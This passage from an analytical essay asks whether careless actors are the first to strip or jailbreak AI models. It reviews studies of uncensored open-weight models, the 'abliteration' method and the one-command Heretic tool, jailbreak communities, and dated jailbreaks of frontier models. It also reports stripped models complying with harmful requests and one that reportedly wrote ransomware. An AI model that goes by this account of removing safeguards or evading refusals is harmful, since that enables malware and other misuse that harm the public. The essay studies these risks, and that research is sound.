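The strongest other pattern in the data was that players tended to copy their rivals. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to an unsafe move were almost twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to play less safely than players who were ahead, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses, and it applied when both players had just played safe.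 After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was no longer associated with safer play.

The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that rivals affect people's caution, but it doesn't show that personal differences are unimportant. People who began with an unsafe move were more likely to make unsafe moves later, which may reflect a lasting trait that the gambling test missed. Setbacks also harmed only the player who took the risk, so the experiment measured willingness to gamble with one's own earnings, not how much weight people gave to harm to others. Winners tended to play less safely than losers, as the selection hypothesis predicts, but the rules made this likely by letting unsafe players move faster.

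### When careful and reckless developers behave alike

Game theory suggests that competition can remove all visible differences between careful and reckless developers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models two or more developers who each decide how tightly to restrict a technology. If the loosest restrictions pass an unknown danger point, a catastrophe harms every developer equally. Otherwise, the developers compete for a prize, and looser restrictions give a better chance of winning.

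A developer with tighter restrictions than a rival gains no safety from them, because the rival's looser restrictions already determine the risk. They only reduce its chance of winning, so it does better by loosening them to match the rival's. Polborn shows that all developers choose equal restrictions in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where each makes a definite choice and none could do better by changing only its own. This holds even if they disagree about how much risk the prize is worth. The developer that values winning most determines which levels of restriction can last.

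The resulting risk can be high even if no developer cares much about winning. Suppose there are two developers, risk rises in proportion to looseness, and even the more reckless developer values the prize at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If a technology 10% stronger than the rival's gives a 57% chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is about 7% by Polborn's formula. This rises to about 42% if the same advantage gives a 95% chance of winning.

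This result fits poorly with the hypothesis that the least cautious developers go first. If all the developers are equally unrestrained and equally capable, the one that was reckless to begin with is no more likely to win than the others, even though its presence made them less careful. A researcher who judged caution by how the developers behaved during the race would find no difference between them, which is another reason to look for signs of caution from before it began.

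Polborn's result depends on developers being able to loosen restrictions at no cost. If loosening them is costly, as investing in a dangerous technology is, he finds that developers who care considerably less about winning may hold back after all. The model also assumes that everyone is competing for the same prize. This may be roughly true of frontier developers, but a careful programmer loses little by leaving a model's safeguards in place when someone else removes them, and so has no reason to match the least careful person.

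Suspicion can have a similar effect to recklessness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance a technology that might cause a disaster, and each can stop at any time. Suppose each would prefer to stop if the other did. If each thinks it sufficiently likely that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, both keep going until disaster strikes, even if neither is crazy.

Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous depends on the model. In Polborn's 2025 model, the risk is highest with two developers, as long as no developer values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. With more rivals, loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to win a developer the prize. In the first example above, the risk falls from about 7% with two developers to 4.5% with five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion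 about companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, companies must divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed as more companies enter.

In the 2026 model, companies with enough competitors keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The newer model is more realistic because it treats safety work as using up money and staff, but neither paper tests its predictions against what companies have done.

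### What rewards change

Rewards can raise careful people's attempt rates without making them less careful. Many software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find and report security flaws. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum payment for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the reports Google received before and after the change.

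Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while two Google programmes that had not changed their payments saw no significant increase. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few of them were highly productive, and experienced participants shifted to more valuable flaws. The researchers acknowledge that something else may have contributed to the increase, but the timing and the comparison programmes make the higher payments a plausible cause.

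They suggest two kinds of bug hunter: professionals, who are motivated by payment, and incidental finders, who come across flaws while using Google's products and care less about the exact amount. Professionals can easily have higher attempt rates than careless amateurs, because someone who works on a problem for 40 hours a week spends 20 times as long on it as a hobbyist who spends two. Suppose a reward turns 50 of the 1,000 researchers in the worked example into professionals with an attempt rate of 0.04, twice that of the careless actors. The careless actors' share of first attempts then falls from 33% to 20%. They are still over-represented, because the other 950 researchers rarely make an attempt.

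Rewards also affect when people make their attempts. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 bounty programmes on the HackerOne platform in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). In the busiest programmes, most discoveries came within weeks of launch. The difficulty of finding flaws then rose faster than the payments, and researchers moved on to newer programmes. If newly released AI models attract skilled people in the same way, those people will be most active when the first attempts take place.

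Rewards can include reputation as well as money. Some bounty programmes pay nothing and rely on the reputation researchers gain from a discovery, and Maillart and colleagues note that finding a rare or critical flaw can make a career. Academic researchers gain credit for publishing a result first. Criminals can profit from an attack, and skilled people can earn money by helping them through a black market for software flaws. A large enough reward can attract both cautious and incautious people, so its effect on who goes first depends on whom it attracts.

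The kind of reward also affects what happens after an attempt. A bounty pays for a private report, so the finder does not need to release an attack. Academic credit depends on telling people about the work, though a team can publish its findings and withhold the program, as the New York University team did with its AI-run ransomware. Profit from an attack usually depends on harming someone.

Drawing in more careful people can therefore have mixed results. Suppose a reward triples the attempt rate of all 1,000 researchers in the original example, and they still release their results 10% of the time. The careless share of first attempts falls from 33% to 14%, and their share of first releases from 82% to 60%. But because the researchers now release results three times as often, while the careless actors release as often as before, the average wait for the first release falls from 6.4 days to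 4.7. That leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

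## Who first removes the safeguards from open-weight models?

On the public record, hobbyists removed safeguards from open-weight models before academics did. They were publishing uncensored models in the spring of 2023, about half a year before the best-known early research on the subject. In 2024 academics found a faster method, which hobbyists adopted within weeks. Since late 2025 a free program has let almost anyone remove safeguards with one command.

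### From hobbyists to a single command

Some models never had safeguards to remove. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 36 uncensored models that were on Hugging Face by March 2022. One was GPT-J, which its makers had never trained to refuse requests. New uncensored models became much more common from April 2023, with 42 that month and 872 in March 2025.

The programmer Eric Hartford was among the first hobbyists to become well known for this work. In May 2023 he released an uncensored version of WizardLM, a chatbot trained on example conversations. He made it by deleting the examples in which the chatbot refused or moralised and training a new model on the rest. He did not modify the finished WizardLM, so a definition that covers only changes to finished models would exclude him.

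Hartford gave his reasons in the post *Uncensored Models* (2023). He argued that refusals reflect American values that other people need not share and get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with an evil character. He also thought that a program on his own computer should do what he wanted, and that people who wanted safeguards could add their own to a model that started without any.

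That autumn, the academic paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, could undo a finished chatbot's refusals, even when the people doing the training used harmless examples and had no wish to remove anything. The first removal may therefore have been an accident that nobody noticed. Deliberate removal was also cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200.

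The faster method came from Andrew Arditi and his colleagues. As Stokel-Walker describes it, they discovered that a small part of a model could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made the model much more willing to answer. They posted early results online in April 2024. By June 4, before their full paper was out, the engineer Maxime Labonne had published a guide to the method, which hobbyists call "abliteration". Few people worked out the details for themselves. Lin and colleagues found 548 models made this way. For 180 of them, the producers named the script they had used, and they named only six different scripts.

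A hobbyist was first to popularise uncensored models, and academics were first with the method now most widely used. In November 2025 another hobbyist, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automated that method with Heretic, a program that removes a model's safeguards with a single command. Developers can also remove safeguards before anyone else does, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it tested harmful fine-tuning on its own open-weight model before releasing it.

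### Who publishes uncensored models

The most detailed count comes from 10a Labs, which searched Hugging Face for material published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything posted by 15 prolific producers. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates into categories and rejected 30% as false matches. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 blends of uncensored models with others, and 178 harmful datasets.

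At least 1,055 accounts had produced an original. Of these, 61% had published only one, while 22 accounts had published 31% of all the originals, or about 49 each. If an account's chance of being first with a new model is proportional to its output, one of those 22 would be first in about three releases out of ten, and one of the roughly 640 single-model accounts would be first in about two. The 22 prolific accounts are only 2% of producers, so their attempt rate is far higher than that of the rest. The reason could be skill, spare time, automation, enthusiasm or low caution, which can't be distinguished from the counts alone.

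Repackaging is even more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, which let people run a model on an ordinary computer. The largest account made 36% of the total. It takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with people who use its copies. Uncensored models make up only 6% of the more than 26,000 models produced by the third-largest account.

An account that converts thousands of models semi-automatically may never consider whether a particular one is safe to share. The unilateralist's curse assumes that someone makes this judgment, so it describes these accounts poorly. They are incautious because they copy whatever is popular or requested without judging it. Other people made about 1,800 copies from one producer's 192 originals, and these copies remain available even if the producer later changes their mind.

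On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs also identified 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, cybersecurity tools 16%, and document-processing programs 16%. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75% ambiguous, because people could use them for harmless or harmful purposes.

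The people who build these applications mostly use whatever is easy to install. 30% of the applications use Hartford's later Dolphin models, mainly because they are available by default through Ollama, which lets people download and run a model with one command. Of the applications' instruction files, 43% mention Ollama and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One GitHub user built a hacking assistant and a malware generator on an early Dolphin model. Someone with harmful aims therefore doesn't need to be among the first to remove a model's safeguards, or even know how to remove them.

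The error rate for these numbers is unknown, because GPT-5 classified each item only once and nobody checked a sample by hand. This matters most for the 25% figure, since the line between a malicious hacking tool and a legitimate security tool is partly a matter of wording. The search also missed private copies and other sites, including Chinese ones such as ModelScope. Because it began in January 2024, it can't show who was first in 2023.

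### What the one-command tool changed

In a test by the Financial Times and the AI security company Alice, published in May 2026, a journalist used the program Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to a summary by the law firm Akerman. Heretic's release is a natural experiment because it changed one condition, was outside researchers' control, and lets them compare the periods before and after it.

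10a Labs found that producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The tool accounted for no models in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's output.

Based on the November figures, people made about 106 models without the tool, slightly more than the earlier monthly average of 89. So the tool mostly added to existing production, but it probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If its share was similar throughout to the roughly 54% it still had in early 2026, producers were making around 155 models a month by other or unrecorded methods, well above the earlier average. Some of these may be Heretic models whose producers didn't say so, since 21% of all originals carry no sign of the method used. Others may reflect growth that was already under way, which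 a 22-month average would hide. The rise from 89 to 338 models a month is best read as an upper limit on the tool's effect.

10a Labs also credits the tool with expanding the number of producers from roughly 640 to over 1,055. The second figure matches its total for the whole period, so it looks like a running total. If so, about 640 accounts had published an uncensored model before the tool existed, and about 415 more did so in the following four and a half months. The rate of new producers rose from about 29 a month to about 92.

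Many of the newcomers apparently used something other than Heretic. Heretic's users published an average of 4.6 models each and accounted for 54% of the output after its release, or roughly 820 models. That implies only about 180 users, fewer than half of the 415 newcomers even if every user was new. Unlabelled Heretic models could close some of the gap, but the tool may have affected how much people produced more than how many took part.

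It is unclear whether easier access brought in less careful people or only more people. The available evidence points slightly against the idea that easier tools attract people with only a passing interest, who may have thought little about the risks. Only 48.7% of Heretic's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods, even though Heretic's users had only a few months to publish a second. But this may just mean that a second model takes very little work, and someone who publishes repeatedly can still be careless.

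The misuse data are no clearer. The 25% of applications classed as malicious is a figure for the whole period, so it can't be used to compare misuse before and after Heretic. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but the surge began in mid-2025, months before Heretic. 10a Labs connects it to the growth of Ollama instead. A proper test would compare how cautious older and newer producers were, using evidence such as what they wrote about risks when they published a model, or how many of them restricted access to it.

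When there are more producers, the first careless release can come sooner even if the newcomers are no less careful than anyone else. Suppose that 10% of producers were careless both before and after the tool. There would be 64 careless producers at its release and about 106 by March 2026. If all of them were active and equally quick, the average wait for the first careless release of a new model would fall by about 40%. Careless producers would still make 10% of first releases, so the change would not support the hypothesis that the least cautious go first, but everyone else would have less time to prepare.

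The tool also makes differences in skill matter less, so who goes first depends more on who wants to, who is watching for the release and who has a suitable computer.

### Producers and misusers

Three studies overlap in what they count, but they measure different things.

| | 10a Labs | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | March 2026 | September 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models found | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | 8,608, originals and copies together | 11,598, about 75% of them compressed copies |
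| Evidence on misuse | 411 of 1,643 GitHub applications classed as malicious | None (tested whether 20 modified models complied with harmful requests) | 14 of 229 GitHub applications and 43 of 52 websites classed as malicious, plus 32 listings on criminal forums |

Sokhansanj found 1,303 accounts supplying uncensored models and concluded that most belonged to individuals and small teams, not institutions. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads he could track, and twenty supplied 85.8%. He counted producers and repackagers together, so these figures are better evidence of who distributes uncensored models than of who makes them. His evidence on who runs the accounts is also thin, because he relied mainly on account names and pages. He classed the largest account as a single contributor, but 10a Labs notes that the account calls itself a team.

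He also tested whether the modified models work as their producers promise. Twenty of them complied with 80.0% of 50 harmful requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Compliance did not vary systematically with model size, and one model with 14 billion parameters complied more often than several much larger ones. Someone with modest equipment can therefore produce a model that refuses about as rarely as those made with better equipment.

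Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found only 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build one at home. The advertised uses included erotic role-play, hacking and writing malicious code. Some sellers, including those behind the criminal chatbot WormGPT, said they used GPT-J.

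GPT-J had no safeguards to begin with, so criminals could use it without waiting for anyone to remove the safeguards from a newer model. The first harmful use of an uncensored model may well have come before anyone deliberately removed safeguards. Criminals in the forum listings who used stripped models mostly relied on other people's work, though a skilled criminal who strips models privately would not appear there.

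Lin and colleagues classed 6% of the applications they found on GitHub as malicious, while 10a Labs classed 25%. All 14 of Lin's malicious cases were for erotic role-play or storytelling, whereas 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools, not all of which it treated as malicious, and nine dedicated malware generators. Lin's team searched for the names of known models, and two security professionals then reviewed the results by hand. 10a Labs also searched for terms describing the applications, which would bring in more that advertise a harmful purpose, and its data extend eight months later. The manual review makes Lin's figure more reliable for the applications it covers, but 10a Labs covered many more. Both estimates support the conclusion that most published applications are not openly malicious.

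The websites look worse, as Lin's team classed 43 of 52 as offering malicious services. But the team counted erotic role-play as malicious in itself, and 37 of the sites provided it. Only ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children, which is a serious harm, but a reader who doesn't consider legal role-play between adults malicious would reach a much lower total.

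### How long the first copy takes

Weidmann's figure of 90 minutes for Gemma 4 is unusually exact. His advantages were that he wrote the tool and had a reason to show that it worked on a prominent new model. The figure covers only the removal of the safeguards, not the release of the first public copy.

The evidence for other models is rougher. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and the start-up Abliteration announced a version without refusals on August 31, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That puts the delay at a month or less. Abliteration may not have been first, because several individuals have published their own versions of the model.

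Sokhansanj found a similar pattern in monthly totals, which jumped after major releases such as Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral's models that autumn. He suggests that established groups were ready to adapt new models quickly. Monthly totals don't show who was first or by how many days, but the work of individual accounts fits his explanation. One account in the 10a Labs data applied Heretic to 72 families of models in 79 days. Anyone who works at that pace has a good chance of being first to remove a new model's safeguards, whatever they think of the risks.

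The choice of models also suggests that availability matters a great deal. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new uncensored models and copies in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, as Alibaba's Qwen models became widely used. 10a Labs attributes this to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on laptops and home graphics cards, make up 41% of the total. Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% of Sokhansanj's sample to 1.4% after March 2025, and he thinks their safeguards may be harder to remove.

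An uncensored copy will therefore probably appear soonest for a popular model that runs on a home computer. The largest models need expensive hardware, so a company or a well-equipped enthusiast may be the first to remove their safeguards. In either case, being first would not by itself be much evidence of how cautious someone is.

By the time a careful person removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, someone else has often already published a version without them. A researcher who modified ten open-weight models for a paper in November 2026 noted that public versions of this kind already existed for nine of them. He withheld or restricted access to some of his own versions, but that could do little to keep such models out of circulation.

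### What the producers want

Weidmann and Hartford both object to refusals in principle. Weidmann told NPR that "a very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate he does not want to work in. He told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards only "turns a model into an answering machine".

If Weidmann is right about that, he isn't careless to see little risk. But Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that he worries more about some models stripped of their safeguards cheerfully encouraging people who propose violence. A search engine doesn't give a lonely person that encouragement. Weidmann may still think the benefits are worth it, but his description leaves out an effect that a cautious person would want to consider.

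Hartford appears to see more danger. In the notes he published with his uncensored models, he compares them to a knife, a gun or a car and tells users that they are responsible for what they do. He acknowledges that people could get hurt but leaves it to users to prevent harm. As a matter of principle, both men score low on the third part of caution, which is how carefully people share what they make. Weidmann is working to keep his program available if sites such as Hugging Face remove uncensored models. By his own count, reported by Akerman, people had used it to make more than 3,500 model variants by May 2026, with 13 million downloads.

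Sexual role-play is a more common reason to remove safeguards than hacking. In Lin and colleagues' study, the descriptions of 3,446 models mentioned sexual or other adult role-play, while 413 mentioned offensive cybersecurity. Many people who remove safeguards for role-play may never have thought about hacking. But the safeguards against both often depend on the same tendency to refuse, so someone who removes it to write erotica may also publish a model that helps with malware. Doing this is careless but not malicious, unlike running a service for role-play involving child abuse.

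People who work in security often see great risk and cite it as their reason for acting. According to SC Media's *abliteration ai launches service for uncensored ai models*, Abliteration's co-founder told reporters that the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. 商傳媒 reports that the company's models will not write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. But the company sells access to the public through a website, and a defender's simulated attack can require the same help as a criminal's real one. Its argument that it helps defenders would be stronger if it checked who its customers were.

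Other producers advertise the danger. Stokel-Walker found that the makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative describe it as built for offensive cybersecurity and claim that in tests it wrote working ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. Another producer takes the small precaution of requiring people to accept conditions before they download its stripped version of the same model. These producers can't plausibly have overlooked the risk. They may believe that their users are mostly defenders, or they may not care.

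People can profit after a model's safeguards are first removed as well as before. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, paid Hartford to make an uncensored model. Other people then made 73 copies, and 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used either this model or the company's service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT. Payment gives producers a reason to work quickly and reach many users. It also gives a company a reputation and customers to lose, which could encourage some restraint, as Abliteration's limits on child abuse material may show.

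Criminals and extremists mostly appear in these sources as users. NPR reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls was advised to try Heretic. Both cases are anecdotes, and the first is only the user's own claim. But they fit the forum listings and the applications built on old Dolphin models, in which people with harmful aims relied on what hobbyists had already made.

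Researchers have the clearest record of concern about harm. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a tool that a team there built to simulate attacks on open-weight models, so that others can test and improve defences. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said that defences don't yet appear strong enough to keep a released model safe from anyone who chooses to modify it. But publishing a method can spread a capability further than publishing a model. NPR counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face made with the method that Arditi's team discovered, compared with about 600 in 2024. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

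Hobbyists who release uncensored models, then, are usually incautious because they see little danger or believe in sharing, and seldom because they want to hurt anyone. This gives some support to the weak form of the hypothesis for first releases, because people who think a model without safeguards is dangerous have a reason not to upload it. But none of the three studies compares these hobbyists with people who could have done the same and did not. Most of those people probably left the safeguards in place because they have no use for a model without them, so their inaction is not evidence that they are careful.

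## Who first jailbreaks a newly released model?

Jailbreaking looks like a better test of the hypothesis than safeguard removal, because almost anyone can try it. Removing safeguards requires a suitable computer even with a one-command tool, but jailbreaking requires only an account and the ability to write a message. If ability rules out hardly anyone, differences in willingness should show more clearly in who acts. The comparison group is also easier to identify, since it is nearly everyone who uses the model.

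### How many people try

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter of them (231) had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. In the wider sample of 3,270 adults, 36% used chatbots that often, so roughly 9% of UK adults had tried it, not counting occasional users. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information were about equally common reasons.

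Most of the 906 survey participants could not remember a chatbot refusing a request. Of the 351 who could, two in three had tried to get around a refusal, so this is what people usually do when refused, not just a reckless few. However, the survey question was broad enough to include people who reworded a request that the chatbot had misunderstood, and one participant only wanted help with a gory scene in a book. Grosse and Ebert also looked for characteristics that would predict who jailbreaks, including concern about security and privacy, and found none. That concern is largely about one's own data, so it is a weak measure of how careful people are about harming others.

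Jailbreak attempts don't seem to require much sophistication. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared them with ordinary conversations and found substantial overlap in complexity. But the researchers identified attempts by how toxic the user's language was, which would miss a polite request for dangerous information.

### What the early jailbreakers wanted

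The most detailed evidence on motives comes from the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023; final version in *PLOS One*, January 2025). They first approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others.

The interviewees included professors, software engineers, a professional security tester, a game designer, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google. Eight had doctorates, and two had no education beyond high school. One interviewee estimated that the core of the community was at most about a dozen people on Twitter, who swapped ideas in group chats.

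Most of these jailbreakers attacked models in their own time because they were curious or found it fun. The non-professionals usually spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Many were also worried about harm. One wanted to show the public that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have his models under control. Another wanted to warn software developers against building products that an attacker could turn against their users. Some did it for a living or hoped to, and many mentioned the credit they could earn on social media.

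These motives are not the same as low caution. The worried interviewees jailbroke the models because they saw more danger in them than the developers seemed to. Those who did it for fun may have thought less about the risks, but the risks were often small. One of them argued that a rude answer in a private chat hardly matters if only the person who asked for it sees it.

The interviews cannot show what share of jailbreakers are malicious, because Inie and colleagues define the activity they studied as non-malicious and openly shared. They acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. Their recruitment method also favoured people who posted a lot, which fraudsters have no reason to do. The study is good evidence that curious and worried people were among the first to jailbreak ChatGPT, but others may have done it earlier.

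### Communities and criminal services

Studies of the jailbreaks themselves cover some of the people the interviews missed. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where, from early 2023 to 2024, anyone could submit a jailbreak and users could vote on which ones worked. A newcomer could therefore try the most popular jailbreaks on a new model without inventing one.

*Do Anything Now* (2023) found that most jailbreaks appeared on the discussion site Reddit or the chat service Discord before they reached dedicated websites, 23 days later on average. In *PrompTrend* (2025), researchers who tracked several platforms first saw 42.9% of jailbreaks on Discord. When they tested the jailbreaks from Discord, only 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but a group that tries many jailbreaks can still find one that works. If each jailbreak had an independent 2.8% chance of working on a new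 model, a group that tried 25 would have about an even chance of at least one success, and a group that tried 100 would have a 94% chance.

Jailbreaks may have circulated earlier than the dates in these studies, because some users kept theirs private. On Discord, some asked others not to share jailbreaks on public platforms, to avoid detection. Secrecy is therefore not always a sign of caution. Someone who withholds a jailbreak from the public but reports it to the developer is protecting other people, but someone who hides it from both may only want to keep using it.

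Criminals have the same reason to keep quiet, since a jailbreak loses its value once the developer blocks it. *Malla* (2024) documented 14 criminal services and 198 projects that used language models for cybercrime, recovered 182 jailbreaks from them, and identified eight underlying models. Criminals were therefore using many jailbreaks by the start of 2024, but these counts don't show whether they found them before hobbyists did.

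The security company ZeroFox reports in *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) that criminals were still offering each other jailbreaks in June 2026. ZeroFox expects such offers to lower the technical barriers to crime. The offers suggest that many people who want to misuse a model rely on someone else to get past its safeguards, much as criminals relied on hobbyists for uncensored models.

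### Four releases with dates

OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator got past their safeguards within hours (Gülen, 2025, *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*). Pliny posted the result publicly and did not submit it to OpenAI, although the company was running a $500,000 contest for finding weaknesses in the models.

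In the week OpenAI released GPT-5, at least three groups of researchers at security companies told SC Media or announced elsewhere that they had jailbroken it within a day. One of them, NeuralTrust, had needed two days to jailbreak xAI's Grok 4, according to Slashdot's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' For Enterprise*. Publicising a jailbreak of a famous new model is good advertising for a company that sells protection. These companies were probably not the first to succeed, since OpenAI said that testers inside and outside OpenAI had already spent about 5,000 hours attacking the model.

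The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. That day Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models at Britain's AI Security Institute, announced that his colleagues had developed a jailbreak "within a few hours of access". He added that two more days of work had extended it to some multi-step tasks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The team must therefore have begun before the public could use the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the institute among the organisations that tested the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

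At least three other parties also reported early jailbreaks of Fable 5:

- Pliny published one within days of the launch, and it spread widely. Anthropic disputed a claim of this kind, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, and said that it was not a real jailbreak.
- Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to attack one. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that they took this to the US Commerce Department.
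- 0DIN (2026), a company that offers tools for testing models against known jailbreaks, said that it already had 11 that worked when Pliny's made the news. It had counted 91 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7.

Which of these was first depends on how much a jailbreak has to unlock to count. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which produce answers blocked only as a precaution, from universal ones, which open up a wide range of harmful behaviour. By Anthropic's account, every jailbreak reported by June 30 was minor and nobody had found a universal one. Davies had described his team's work as substantial progress toward a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has an interest in playing the findings down, but it checked the Amazon result against other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws.

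The institute was also early to jailbreak GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched in July 2026. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. The testers had much more access to the system than an ordinary user has, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly the public could have done it.

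For both 2026 models, then, the first people known to have bypassed the safeguards were government testers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how they share the problems they find with the companies, which is evidence of their caution apart from the attempt itself. Their being first counts against the strong form of the hypothesis for first attempts. But the developers chose who got early access, so it is mainly evidence that access decides the order. It doesn't show who would have been first if everyone had started on the same day.

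With public releases, people get access at closer to the same time, and the first known jailbreakers were an enthusiast with a reputation to maintain and companies with something to sell. They had practice, methods that had worked before, and a reason to watch for the launch. Millions of other people were willing to try, so willingness alone can't explain why these few came first.

### Harder safeguards bring skill back

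Fewer people are also able to jailbreak models where the stakes are highest. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. Davies (2025) made a similar comparison in *State of Jailbreaks*, where the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, though his team had still broken every system it tested.

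If an amateur takes ten times as long as an expert, a jailbreak that takes the expert 10 minutes takes the amateur 100, and either could be first on the evening of a release. A jailbreak that takes the expert 7 hours takes the amateur 70. A professional can finish that in a day, while an amateur with two free hours each evening needs five weeks. The ratio of ten is an assumption, but any large gap in skill has the same effect. As safeguards improve, more of the first jailbreaks should come from people with expertise and time, regardless of how cautious they are.

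Safeguards have continued to improve. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts that sought prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But protection varies by type of request and type of model. Davies reported that his team needed five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. He also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Anyone can jailbreak a model to get crude or embarrassing answers, but this is much less true of the capabilities that could cause a disaster.

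### Careless in trying, or in sharing?

Trying to jailbreak a chatbot is weak evidence of low caution, because millions of people have tried it, usually for harmless reasons, and so have people whose job is to prevent misuse. People differ much more in what they do with a jailbreak that works. For Fable 5 alone, testers worked with the developer, researchers went to a government, and an enthusiast went public.

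Publishing a jailbreak of a closed model is less reckless than publishing an uncensored model, because the developer can respond. Many of the methods that Inie and colleagues' interviewees demonstrated soon stopped working, partly because the community discussed them so openly. But anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer acts. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks gives the maximum score for ease of discovery to a public jailbreak and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

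Some people may publish jailbreaks because they see no better option. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need to give outside researchers effective ways to report what they find. This excuse is weak for gpt-oss, since OpenAI was offering money for reports. OpenAI also couldn't have fixed the copies people had already downloaded, so publishing had less benefit than it would for a closed model. But anyone with the weights could have removed the safeguards entirely, so the jailbreak may have added little to what a determined person could do.

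The Amazon researchers reported their finding to officials rather than the public, but the government's response still led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all users for 19 days. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same flaws, the suspension prevented little harm.

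## When a model is withheld, who reproduces it first?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user gives it. OpenAI withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, and published smaller versions in stages. Outsiders trained at least two copies of the largest version that year. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he would release his and then decided against it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released theirs in August. OpenAI published the original in November.

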